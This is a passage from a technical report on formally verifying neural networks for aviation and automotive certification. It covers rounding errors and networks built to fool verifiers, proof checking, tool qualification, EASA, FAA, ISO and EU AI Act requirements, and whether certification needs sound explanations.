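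The competition now includes a version of this test. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every query in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so a tool could avoid errors by never returning "proved". The 2026 version also included queries whose property holds. Ladner and colleagues list 8 incorrect results for NeuralSAT on its 60 queries, 1 for α,β-CROWN and none for PyRAT or Vibecheck.

Over the whole main track, the totals were 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 10 for ACT and 1 for α,β-CROWN. These totals include missing counterexamples as well as false proofs, and only a false proof can make an explanation unsound. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, which its developer attributes to a late bug in the code that prepares counterexamples.

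### Rounding

The formulas for robustness and soundness assume real numbers, but most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

With exact numbers, or in 64-bit arithmetic, both lines give 1.

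Rounding errors in a verifier's own calculations can make its result wrong. Zombori and colleagues exploited this in 2021 with a network that triggered numerical errors in the optimisation software inside verifiers. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity retested that network on several verifiers. Of the eight verifier configurations that produced a result, three still accepted the network.

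The usual remedy is outward rounding, in which the program rounds the lower end of the interval down and the upper end up whenever a bound is not exactly representable. In the first sum, 100,000,001 lies between two representable numbers, so the interval becomes [100,000,000, 100,000,008]. After the subtraction it is [0, 8], which contains both the exact answer, 1, and the computed answer, 0.

Outward rounding always encloses the exact result, but it may exclude the result another computer calculates. A verifier that adds the numbers in the second order never rounds, so its interval is [1, 1]. If the deployed network adds them in the first order, it computes 0, which is outside the proven interval. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as a real computer runs it. They prove that interval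 bounds and the main methods built on them do not guarantee practical soundness when the order of operations can vary. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the deployed network would still round.

They demonstrated the problem on a handwritten-digit classifier with 98.11 per cent accuracy, which they altered so that certain rounding behaviour would switch it to wrong predictions. One version kept its accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic but fell to 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another was sensitive to the order of additions and failed in five of eight combinations of software library, processor and batch size (the number of images processed together). On one graphics processor, changing only the batch size from 1 to 10 raised its accuracy from 0.11 to 98.11 per cent.

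Szász and colleagues then gave the altered networks to ten verifier configurations. All ten missed the change that depended on precision. All ten detected the easiest of the three changes that depended on order, four detected the next, and none detected the hardest. An earlier attack by Jia and Rinard, also from 2021, worked only when the verifier and the deployed network used different precisions. The newer attacks show that matching the precision is not enough.

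The hardest change never took effect in any of the eight environments, and all these networks were built to deceive. Ordinary rounding errors are much smaller. For a sum of n terms in any order, a standard result of numerical analysis limits the error to about

(n − 1) · u · (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|),

where u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, in 32-bit arithmetic. If 1,000 terms have absolute values that add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.006. For the sum with 100 million the limit is about 24, which would warn an engineer about the large numbers that cancel. A verifier could add this error to its bounds at every layer and so cover every order, but the bounds would become looser, especially in deep networks.

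Rounding also affects ordinary borderline cases. On a benchmark of 50 cruise control queries, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one query therefore received both a proof and a counterexample, but the organisers penalised none of the three tools, probably because the rules allow a tolerance. A counterexample that meets the output condition only to within 0.0001 earns full points for the tool that found it, but does not count against a tool that returned "proved".

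Developers have corrected only part of the rounding problem. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for calculations on an ordinary processor, which would mean that the verifier's own rounding errors don't invalidate its proof about the exact network. Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT, and they knew of no verifier that is practically sound when the order of operations can change from run to run.

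### The network after conversion

Before deploying a network, engineers often quantise it, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. A compiler may then merge or reorder operations for a particular chip. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls the resulting mismatch between the verified and the deployed network the implementation gap.

Suppose an engineer quantises the example network by rounding every weight to the nearest quarter. The weights 0.8 and 0.7 both become 0.75, so h2 and h3 cancel and the margin becomes 0.5 − h1. At the input (1, 1, 1) with ε = 0.78, {x3} was a sound explanation of the original network, with a smallest margin of 0.04. In the quantised network, the margin falls to −0.06 when x1 and x2 drop to 0.22, so {x3} is no longer a sound explanation, even though the proof for the original network was correct.

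The applicant can transfer a proof to the converted network by also proving a limit d on how much the conversion can change the margin. If the proven margin is larger than d throughout the perturbation set, the class cannot change. Here d is 0.1, because the quantised margin differs from the original by 0.1·x3. The explanation {x1} has a proven margin of at least 0.5, so it still holds after quantisation, while {x3}, with a proven margin of 0.04, does not. An assessor therefore needs the size of the proven margin as well as the proof result.

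A more direct solution is to verify the converted network. If it uses integers, sums give the same result in any order unless a number overflows. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which behaves similarly, as a possible route to practical soundness. For floating-point networks, they expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the hardware, such as a fixed order of operations. Bound propagation is then sound if it follows the same order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed network. An applicant can more plausibly meet that condition on a dedicated flight computer than on a shared graphics processor.

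### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can produce a proof that a separate program checks, so an assessor does not have to trust the verifier itself. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes this method for the Marabou verifier. The proof is a tree that follows the verifier's division of the query into cases. At the end of each branch, the proof must show that the remaining linear constraints contradict each other.

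In the earlier query on the example network in which only x3 varies, a counterexample would have to satisfy

0.5 + 0.8·x3 − 0.7·x3 ≤ 0.

The range of x3 also gives −x3 ≤ 0. Multiplying this by 0.1 and adding it to the first line leaves 0.5 ≤ 0, which is false, so no counterexample exists. The proof only needs to record the multipliers. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other. The checker goes through the tree, confirms that every division covers all the cases, and does the multiplication and addition at the end of each branch. If a rounding error caused the verifier to give a wrong result, the sum does not produce a contradiction, and the user receives a warning.

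The checker can itself be wrong. Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) replaced it with one that uses arbitrary-precision numbers and is written in Imandra, a system in which programmers can also prove properties of their code. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) then proved the core of such a checker correct, including its use of the Farkas lemma. According to the same paper, proving a mature verifier correct directly is close to infeasible, because a verifier is a complex library for several platforms. The more reliable checkers are slower than the C++ one.

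Proof size is a harder limit. A counterexample is one short list of numbers, but a proof may need a branch for every combination of unit states that the verifier examined. If every path splits in two 20 times, the proof tree has about a million leaves. With 1,000 multipliers of 8 bytes at each leaf, the proof takes up about 8 gigabytes. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing facts that the verifier learned during its search but that the proof does not need. The best method made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, but added 7 to 20 per cent to verification time. It would shrink the proof in the example to between about 1.5 and 5.3 gigabytes.

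Producing a proof also slows the verifier down, because it must turn off optimisations that the proof format does not support. Elboher and colleagues propose combining proofs with abstraction, which merges similar units to make a smaller network. One part of the proof shows that the property holds for the smaller network, and the other shows that the smaller network's output ranges contain every output of the original. For the example network, the first part would prove the property for the version with 0.1·h2, and the second would show that h2 and h3 are always equal. Smaller networks should have smaller proofs, but Elboher and colleagues present only a framework, without an implementation or measurements.

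Finding a sound explanation takes many verifier queries, but only the last one needs a proof. The program can search with a fast verifier that produces no proofs, then run a slower, proof-producing one on the final set of free pixels. If the slower verifier cannot finish, the applicant can fix more pixels and try again, but the explanation will be larger.

### Qualifying the tool

In avionics, an applicant who replaces a review or a test with a tool's result, and doesn't check that result by other means, must show that the tool is fit for that purpose. DO-330, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011, explains how to do this, a process called tool qualification. It is required in addition to what DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, requires of the proof method.

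A verifier can fail to reveal an error in the flight software but cannot introduce one, and DO-330 puts such tools in one of the two least demanding of its five qualification levels. The stricter of the two applies when the applicant uses the result to justify omitting other checks on the most critical software, which is probably how an applicant would want to use a proof about a landing aid. Even at that level, α,β-CROWN would be difficult to qualify because it depends on a large machine learning library, graphics processor software and, for some queries, Gurobi. Benchmarks with planted counterexamples could form part of the test evidence, but a tool that passes them may still have bugs.

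If an independent checker examines every proof, the applicant can argue that only the checker needs qualification, because the verifier's output is checked by other means. Qualifying the checker is easier because it is much smaller, its core may already have a correctness proof, and it changes less often than a verifier that competes every year. How the verifier was developed would also matter less. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with an AI coding assistant, had no incorrect results in the main track, but a clean competition record is weaker evidence than a checked proof for the specific query. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

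The argument works only if the checker receives the right problem. If it takes its equations from the verifier's reading of the network file, a mistake like the one about average pooling can pass unnoticed, because the proof will be correct for the wrong network. The checker should therefore read the network and the specification itself, and the applicant has to qualify the code that does this too. The applicant still has to show that the network in the file matches the one on the aircraft.

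## What certification rules ask for

None of the main aviation, road or EU rules in force in October 2026 requires an explanation of a network's output to be formally sound. DO-333, the avionics supplement on formal methods, requires soundness only of the method behind a proof, and only when an applicant chooses to rely on one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has further proposals pending, but its September summary of them for a conference of aviation authorities mentions no requirement for formally sound explanations (EASA, 2026).

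These texts differ in legal force. An EU regulation is binding. Specifications and acceptable means of compliance rank below it and describe a way of meeting the regulation that the agency will accept, though an applicant may propose another. An industry standard such as DO-178C carries regulatory weight only when an authority recognises it. A notice of proposed amendment is a draft for comment, and concept papers and research reports are not binding.

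### Traceable requirements and learned weights

DO-178C, which RTCA published in 2011, is the usual basis for approving airborne software. It sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where it has no effect on safety. At the higher levels, developers trace each system requirement through more detailed requirements to the source code, and trace every test back to a requirement. They also measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function.

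A neural network fits this scheme badly. In the example network, no requirement about classes A and B would lead an engineer to the weight 0.8. Training could also have produced 0.1·h2 instead of 0.8·h2 − 0.7·h3, because the network would compute the same function.

Code coverage doesn't help either, because it measures only the code that multiplies the weights, and the weights determine the network's behaviour. Suppose all three units share one piece of ReLU code. A single test at (1, 1, 1) runs every line and takes both branches, because h1 is inactive and h2 is active. Coverage is then complete, but the test doesn't show what happens at (0, 0, 1), where the class flips.

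### Soundness in DO-333

DO-333 appeared with DO-178C and lets an applicant replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The applicant must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, justify every assumption, and justify the claim that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it may not. This report has so far used the same definition for a sound verifier.

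The supplement does not require the method to be complete, so a verifier may return "unknown", but the applicant then needs other evidence for that property. SobolBox's "high-confidence" verdicts would not count as formal analysis, however many samples they were based on. The applicant would also have to justify any assumption that rounding errors are harmless.

Under DO-333, formal analysis earns credit when it shows that software meets a requirement, so a sound explanation does not automatically qualify. Few requirements will state that a certain set of 355 pixels is enough to guarantee the class "keep right". It is easier to require that the output stay unchanged over a stated range of brightness, which a robustness proof could address. The applicant could still submit the explanation as supporting material, as with a saliency map, but would have to meet the soundness condition before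 using it to replace a test.

### EASA's 2024 concept paper

DO-178C and DO-333 leave a gap in their coverage of learned weights, and EASA's concept paper for machine learning is the most detailed official attempt to fill it. Issue 02, published in March 2024, sets out objectives for applicants and "anticipated" means of meeting them. EASA states that the paper is not definitive guidance, but the agency can apply it to an individual project through a certification review item, a document that records how the agency and the applicant will handle a matter the existing rules don't cover.

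The paper proposes replacing traceability from requirements to code with learning assurance, in which the applicant shows that errors in the data and the training process have been found and corrected, and that the network generalises and is robust. The proposal covers only networks that stay frozen after approval, which excludes, for example, a landing aid that keeps learning in service.

EASA also limits how critical the network may be. For supervised learning, the agency will not at first accept machine learning components at development assurance levels A or B, the two highest levels, which correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures. For unsupervised learning, it will accept only level D. The paper also rules out reducing the assurance level of items in the part of the system that contains the network, so an applicant cannot lower the network's level by relying on a backup component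 there.

If a wrong runway position from the landing aid in the first section could by itself cause a crash, its network would need level A. Because of the cap, the current guidance gives no route to approval at that level. For now, EASA is not prepared to accept a network for functions whose failures must meet the one-in-a-billion target. The agency's reasons are limited operational experience and the lack of accepted methods for several objectives at the highest levels.

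#### The operational design domain

The concept paper distinguishes two descriptions of the conditions of use. The operational domain describes them for the whole system, including geography and weather. The operational design domain (ODD) refines this for the part that contains the network, in enough detail to guide data collection. For a landing aid, the ODD might list distance from the runway, approach angle, cloud, time of day and runway markings.

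EASA adds that the allowed range of one parameter may depend on another. For example, an ODD might include low visibility only when the aircraft is close to the runway. A perturbation set that varies visibility and distance independently would include combinations outside the ODD, and a verifier could return one of these as a counterexample.

The applicant should also design the system to monitor in flight whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution. The distinction is useful because every frame may be within range while the mix of frames drifts away from the training data, for example when an airline moves the aircraft to a route with far more dusk landings.

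#### Robustness and formal methods

Several objectives relate directly to what a verifier can prove. The applicant should verify that the trained model is stable under input fluctuations such as sensor noise across the whole ODD, including edge cases. The perturbation size should be representative of the ODD. An ε chosen because the verifier can handle it would not meet this requirement unless the applicant also showed that real noise stays below it.

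A separate objective covers adverse conditions, such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the expected distribution, and adversarial cases. For this objective, EASA calls formal methods "promising" but "limited to local evaluations" in the current state of research. Its example uses a verifier only for its counterexamples, not its proofs. An optimisation program searches for an input that defeats the network, and the developer adds that input to the training data.

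The term "local" fits sound explanations and the robustness proofs on photographs, because each concerns one image. It fits the taxiing analysis by Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues less well, because that analysis covered a whole stretch of runway, though only in simulated images.

For evidence about unseen images, the concept paper turns to statistical learning theory. One of the bounds it prints limits the gap G between the error rate on the training data and the error rate in operation:

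G < √( (d·ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N ).

N is the number of training images, d measures the complexity of the family of models, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. If d is one million, which is modest for an image network, and δ is 0.001, the formula allows a gap of 55 percentage points with ten million training images and still allows 9 points with a billion.

EASA concedes that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks and points to bounds based on a separate test set, which do not depend on the model's complexity. With 10,000 independent test images, a standard inequality limits the gap between test error and true error to about 1.9 percentage points at 99.9 per cent confidence. Like the sampling bounds discussed earlier, this bound cannot rule out a failure on any particular approach.

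EASA left a research project called MLEAP to refine the robustness and generalisation methods. According to the agency, MLEAP studied practical methods for generalisation, data completeness and robustness. *ForMuLA* (2023), a research report by EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, examines where formal methods could support learning assurance. Neither project created a requirement, and *ForMuLA* is weak evidence about perception because its example network estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings from sensor histories, not camera images.

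### Explanations for crews and for specialists

EASA defines explainability as the capability to provide "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing, but its paper does not require proof that the information is reliable. The paper then divides the audience into groups by what each needs to do with the information.

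| Audience | Main use of an explanation |
|---|---|
| Developers | Relate inputs to outputs, find errors and bias, locate the limits of the model |
| Certification authorities | Support approval and oversight |
| Investigators and maintenance staff | Analyse what the system did in operation |
| Flight crews and air traffic controllers | Anticipate the system's behaviour, understand an output and judge whether it is appropriate |

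The agency calls the needs of the first three groups "development and post-operational" explainability and those of the last group "operational" explainability.

#### Developers and authorities

When explanations are meant for specialists, the applicant first identifies who needs them and why. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between input and output, help to detect remaining bias, and support the claim that there is no unintended behaviour. The applicant then chooses and documents methods, which may explain the model as a whole or a single output.

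EASA's examples of ways to explain single outputs are local approximation, visualisation of activations, and saliency maps. LIME is a local approximation method, and Grad-CAM produces saliency maps. All three kinds of explanation are heuristic. EASA calls the list illustrative and expects it to change with research, so an applicant could propose sound explanations instead, but is not required to.

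The examples fit some of the stated goals better than others. The maps of doctors and nurses described earlier helped people detect bias. A map of one image cannot establish that unintended behaviour is absent, because that is a claim about every input. A sound explanation can support the part of that claim covering one image and its perturbation set.

EASA describes learning assurance as a prerequisite and calls explainability "impractical" without the confidence that learning assurance provides. The paper does not treat explanations as the foundation of the safety case, so an applicant could not use heat maps to make up for too little test data.

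The examples come from an earlier research project with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of explanation methods intended to find gaps in learning assurance that such methods might fill. The project ran from 2020 to 2021, before most of the work on computing sound explanations for image classifiers. According to its disclaimer, the report creates no expectation about any future certification.

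#### Crews

How much explanation a crew needs depends on how much the system does. At Level 1A, where the system only augments what a person perceives, EASA sees no need for explanations beyond what the existing rules for cockpit displays require. EASA's example is an enhanced display of nearby traffic. A camera system that only marked other aircraft would therefore need explanations for developers and authorities but no special ones for pilots.

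From Level 1B upwards, where the system helps to choose a course of action, the crew should receive explanations that are clear, relevant and available at the right time. An explanation is relevant if its recipient can use it to assess whether a decision is appropriate. According to the paper, a long explanation may be useless in a critical situation, and in some such cases the crew will get no benefit from an explanation in real time.

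The agency also lists validity among the attributes of an explanation for crews. This does not seem to require soundness, because the paper allows applicants to reuse the methods chosen for developers, and the only methods it names for developers are heuristic.

Sound explanations are too slow to compute in flight, and a pilot on final approach would have no use for one anyway, because it would be a set of several hundred pixels. The concept paper instead calls for an indication of how confident the system is in its output, and for monitoring of that confidence during operation. A confidence figure is not a proof, but a pilot can respond to a low one by going around.

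#### Investigators

Accident investigators have time to wait for a proof. The recorded data should let them reconstruct the sequence of the system's inputs and outputs before an accident. If the exact image and network survive, an investigator could run a verifier for days to find which parts of the image were enough to make the network output the wrong position.

However, the recording has to preserve the network's input exactly. Uncompressed colour video at 1920 by 1080 pixels and 30 frames per second takes up about 187 megabytes per second, or 1.3 terabytes in two hours. Ordinary video compression saves most of that space but alters pixel values, and a sound explanation of an altered frame may not hold for the original. If the network receives frames reduced to 256 by 256 pixels, recording them without loss takes only about 42 gigabytes in two hours.

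### From guidance to proposed rules

EASA began turning this guidance into rules in 2025. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into a generic framework, detailed means of compliance, and changes to the rules for each aviation domain. The regulations to be amended include the one on initial airworthiness, which covers the approval of aircraft designs. The work is to build on Issue 02, so the 2024 approach to explanations will probably shape the rules.

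The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material, according to the full title given in Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents it as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them.

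Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave the comment period as three months, but it ran longer. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that comments closed in March and that the proposal was still awaiting the agency's responses on 10 September.

A second proposal would apply the generic framework to individual domains. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying it will link the framework to existing aviation regulations. Unmanned Airspace reported that this second proposal was planned for 2026, and in September Ryan still described it as forthcoming. Until that link exists, a manufacturer seeking approval for a landing aid has a draft of general specifications and no binding rule that applies them to aircraft equipment.

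Proposed Issue 03 of the EASA concept paper, dated 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may operate with a person only remotely present or with nobody present. In its consultation announcement, EASA (2026) set a deadline of 12 August for comments and described this as the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap. Issue 03 was still a proposal in September.

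mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, reports that the paper keeps the division between operational and development explainability. It also describes the operational domain and the ODD as a "proxy" for traceability. The applicant can't show that an output came from a written rule, but can show that it occurred inside declared boundaries. The goal, as the post puts it, is bounded and managed uncertainty, since nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system. That leaves room for proofs about parts of the domain without making them compulsory.

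The same post describes a possible provision that would let the agency lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably made operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A blog post is weak evidence for a regulatory detail that may still change. If the provision is kept, evidence that a system improves safety in service could reduce how much evidence about the network itself an applicant needs.

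### The FAA and the joint industry standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no equivalent set of objectives. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a work plan and creates no duties for applicants. It distinguishes learned AI, which is frozen before it enters service, from learning AI, which continues to change, and favours starting with low-risk uses. For individual projects, the agency can settle unusual questions in an issue paper, much as EASA does in a certification review item. US applicants therefore negotiate the required evidence case by case, and one approval does not necessarily determine what the next applicant must show.

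The industry body SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been drafting a common process standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. In 2024 EASA said that its anticipated means of compliance would draw on this work. The standard was still a draft in 2025. Even after publication, an applicant could rely on it for approval only once an authority had recognised it, as with DO-178C.

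### Standards for road vehicles and for neural networks

Road vehicle manufacturers work with several standards, none of which is a law in itself.

| Standard | Subject | Evidence and the place of formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems | Verification graded by risk; formal verification of software units is recommended at the two highest of four levels |
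| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise without any fault | Analysis and tests of the conditions that trigger them |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components in vehicles | Safety requirements for the AI and its data, supported by an assurance argument |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Autonomous products | A safety case that links claims to evidence; no prescribed method |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | Robustness of neural networks in any sector | A method for stating and checking robustness properties formally |

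ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover different causes of failure. If a car misreads a traffic sign partly covered in snow because a memory error corrupted the network's weights, that is a fault under ISO 26262. If it misreads the sign even though the camera, computer and weights all work as designed, ISO 21448 applies. Most of the failures that robustness proofs and sound explanations concern fall under ISO 21448. The formal verification that ISO 26262 recommends was intended for conventional software units with written specifications, so a developer can't simply read that recommendation as advice to verify a perception network.

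ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the closest match to the methods discussed here. It describes properties including stability, which corresponds to local robustness, and relevance, which concerns how strongly individual inputs influence the output. Relevance connects formal methods to explanation, but a measure of each input's influence is not a sound explanation. The standard describes how to state and check such properties, but it does not require manufacturers to check them or set an ε that a traffic-sign recogniser must withstand.

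The operational design domain appears in binding vehicle law. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated driving systems, requires the manufacturer to declare this domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is designed to work. The vehicle must also detect when it reaches the limits of those conditions. A robustness proof could support part of the case for approval, provided the manufacturer can relate the proof's perturbation set to the declared conditions.

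### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Two of its articles on high-risk systems bear on explanations and proofs. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes. Neither article mentions formal proof, and a provider could try to satisfy Article 15 with testing, redundancy or a backup plan.

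*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July. It moved the start of the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation.

Neither date applies directly to aircraft or cars, because the Act leaves both largely to sector law. Article 108 amends the basic aviation regulation so that future rules on AI safety components must take the high-risk requirements into account. Articles 107 and 109 do the same for motor vehicles. Articles 13 and 15 therefore apply to a landing aid only through rules that the aviation authorities write, and NPA 2025-07 is meant to provide those rules. EASA says the Act has to be applied coherently with existing certification processes.

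### What authorities have approved

EASA's September 2026 account of its recent work lists guidance, proposals and research, but no approved perception network. The concept paper's worked examples include a landing guidance system from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing. The agency describes such examples as partial applications of its guidelines, so they are not approvals. Cima and colleagues' test case was a traffic-detection system meant for the market. Their report covers the concepts for assuring it, but is not an approval and does not specify the evidence that one would need. The ten systems that Ryan saw announced as finalists in an EASA competition in September were demonstrations.

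Certification is further along for cars, because authorities approve the function as a whole and do not examine the network separately. New cars in the EU must have intelligent speed assistance, which tells the driver the speed limit and warns them or slows the car when they exceed it. The system may find the limit with a camera, map data or both, and camera versions normally use learned sign recognition. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958 requires a test on real roads, in which the system must show the correct limit for at least 90 per cent of the distance. The manufacturer doesn't have to explain any single reading. A system can therefore pass even if it misreads a particular sign every time, and the driver is expected to notice and override the error.

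## Does certification need sound explanations?

The rules leave open whether authorities should require sound explanations. Formal-methods researchers tend to think that explanations without proofs are unfit for safety-critical work. Marques-Silva, in *Logic-Based Explainability*, calls their use in such work "at best problematic", and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* warns of catastrophic consequences. Wu considers them "inappropriate for use in high-risk scenarios". These researchers also develop the methods they recommend, which is a reason to check each step of their argument, though not to reject it.

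Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Approval needs evidence that the function behaves as intended throughout its declared conditions.
2. An explanation offered as evidence invites the inference that changes outside the marked region do not matter.
3. A heuristic explanation does not support that inference, and nothing in it shows when the inference is wrong.
4. A sound explanation does support it, within its perturbation set.
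5. So an explanation that counts as evidence should be sound.

### Authorities approve systems

A safety engineer could object to the first premise on the grounds that authorities approve whole systems, and a system can be safe even if one part sometimes fails. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, describe aviation certification as a "Swiss cheese" model, in which several imperfect layers of defence make an accident unlikely. Their test case is a network that identifies electrical devices, such as LEDs, from their current and voltage. Mistaking another device for an LED could start a fire, which they rate as catastrophic. They rely on redundant parts of different design and a second network that rejects unfamiliar devices, rather than trying to prove that the first network never makes a mistake.

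A landing aid could work the same way. If a second position source or the pilot catches most wrong positions, the network can fail far more often than once in a billion hours.

The weak point is the assumption that the layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers three programs that vote once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error per vote. The probability that the system fails in an hour is about 10⁻⁸ if their errors are independent, but could be as high as about 1 per cent if they are not. The paper also describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

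Networks trained on the same photographs could easily share a fault too. The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form. The applicant needs evidence about when the network fails, because the other layers have to work at those times, but may not have to show that it almost never fails.

### Explanations used for debugging

Engineers often use heat maps without treating them as proof. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies them to a network that inspects X-ray images of welds (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable"). In one image, the map highlights the dark line where weld metal is missing. According to the paper, a map that does not match an engineer's expectations suggests that the network has either found a new feature or generalises poorly, and either calls for a risk assessment.

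Cima and colleagues, writing for both EASA and the manufacturer Daedalean, recommend a similar use. They describe an aircraft detector that labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a part shaped much like a cone. An explanation that leads engineers to such a fault is useful even if it is not sound.

The second premise concerns a different use of explanations. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), from the certification workgroup of the DEEL research project, lists two purposes for explanations in certification: helping the operator and giving the authority confidence. A heat map of a runway can hardly give an assessor confidence unless the assessor takes it to mean that the network ignores the grass. According to the white paper, concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct were still lacking.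 Cima and colleagues warn that applying explanation methods blindly can create false confidence.

The objection therefore limits the argument but doesn't refute it. Applicants need to prove something about the unmarked pixels if they present heat maps as a reason to trust the network, but not if they present them only as a record of how engineers looked for faults.

### Two networks with the same heat map

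Suppose two networks decide from a photograph whether an aircraft is on the taxiway centreline. A shadow runs beside the line in most of the training images. Let c stand for how visible the line is and s for how visible the shadow is, each from 0 (absent) to 1 (as in the photograph). Each network reports "on the centreline" if its margin is positive:

line network: m = c + s − 1 + ReLU(c − s − ½) − ReLU(s − c − ½)

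shadow network: m = c + s − 1 − ReLU(c − s − ½) + ReLU(s − c − ½)

At the original photograph, both margins are 1 and both gradients are (1, 1). Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also gives (1, 1) for both, because the ReLU terms stay at zero along the whole path. The heat maps are therefore identical, with the line and the shadow equally red. The networks still behave very differently when one of the two disappears:

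| Line | Shadow | Margin, line network | Margin, shadow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 1 | 1 |
| present | absent | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| absent | present | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| absent | absent | −1 | −1 |

On an overcast day, the shadow network misses a visible line. If the aircraft drifts away from the line but stays near a similar shadow, the network reports no problem. An assessor could not detect these failures from the map, because it looks as tidy for the faulty network as for one that works correctly.

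SHAP would distinguish these two networks, with scores of (1.5, 0.5) for the line network and (0.5, 1.5) for the shadow network. But Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies that SHAP cannot distinguish some other pairs.

Sound explanations also distinguish the two networks if both features can vary over their full range. Fixing the line keeps the line network's margin at 0.5 or more for any value of the shadow, so its only minimal explanation is the line. The shadow network's only minimal explanation is the shadow. But if changes are limited to an ε below 0.5, both margins stay at 1 − 2ε or above, so both networks have an empty explanation. At ε = 0.3, an assessor would receive two correct proofs and still not know which network depends on the shadow.

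A manufacturer could check a heat map by testing, which takes much less work than a proof. Someone paints the shadow out of the photograph, runs both networks on the edited version and sees the fault at once. But the edited photograph is then the evidence, and the map only helped in choosing what to edit. An engineer who sees a red centreline on the map may also not think to edit the shadow.

Cima and colleagues compare explanation methods to statistical tests. The null hypothesis is that the network uses the data in a way that does not match its operating conditions, and engineers gather evidence until they can reject it. But a test is informative only if a faulty network would usually give a different result from a good one, and in the example both produce the same map.

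### A thousand images and a billion hours

The fourth premise is true by definition, but a sound explanation covers only one image and its perturbation set, and the aircraft will encounter millions of other images. An applicant could compute explanations, or robustness proofs, for 1,000 representative images and argue that the rest are similar.

If all 1,000 results are good, the sampling formula given earlier limits the failure rate only to about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The bound is the same whether a "failure" is a wrong output or an image for which the proof fails. Each proof covers infinitely many altered images, but it does not tighten this bound on the share of images that lack the property.

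Butler and Finelli convert a system target into a failure rate per input. If a system receives K inputs per hour and may fail with probability P during t hours, each input may fail with probability

p = −ln(1 − P) / (K·t).

For 10 inputs a second and a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, p is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The bound from 1,000 images is about a trillion times larger. This comparison assumes that a single bad frame causes a system failure. That is too pessimistic for a landing aid that combines many frames, but no plausible filter alone would reduce the failure probability by a factor of a trillion.

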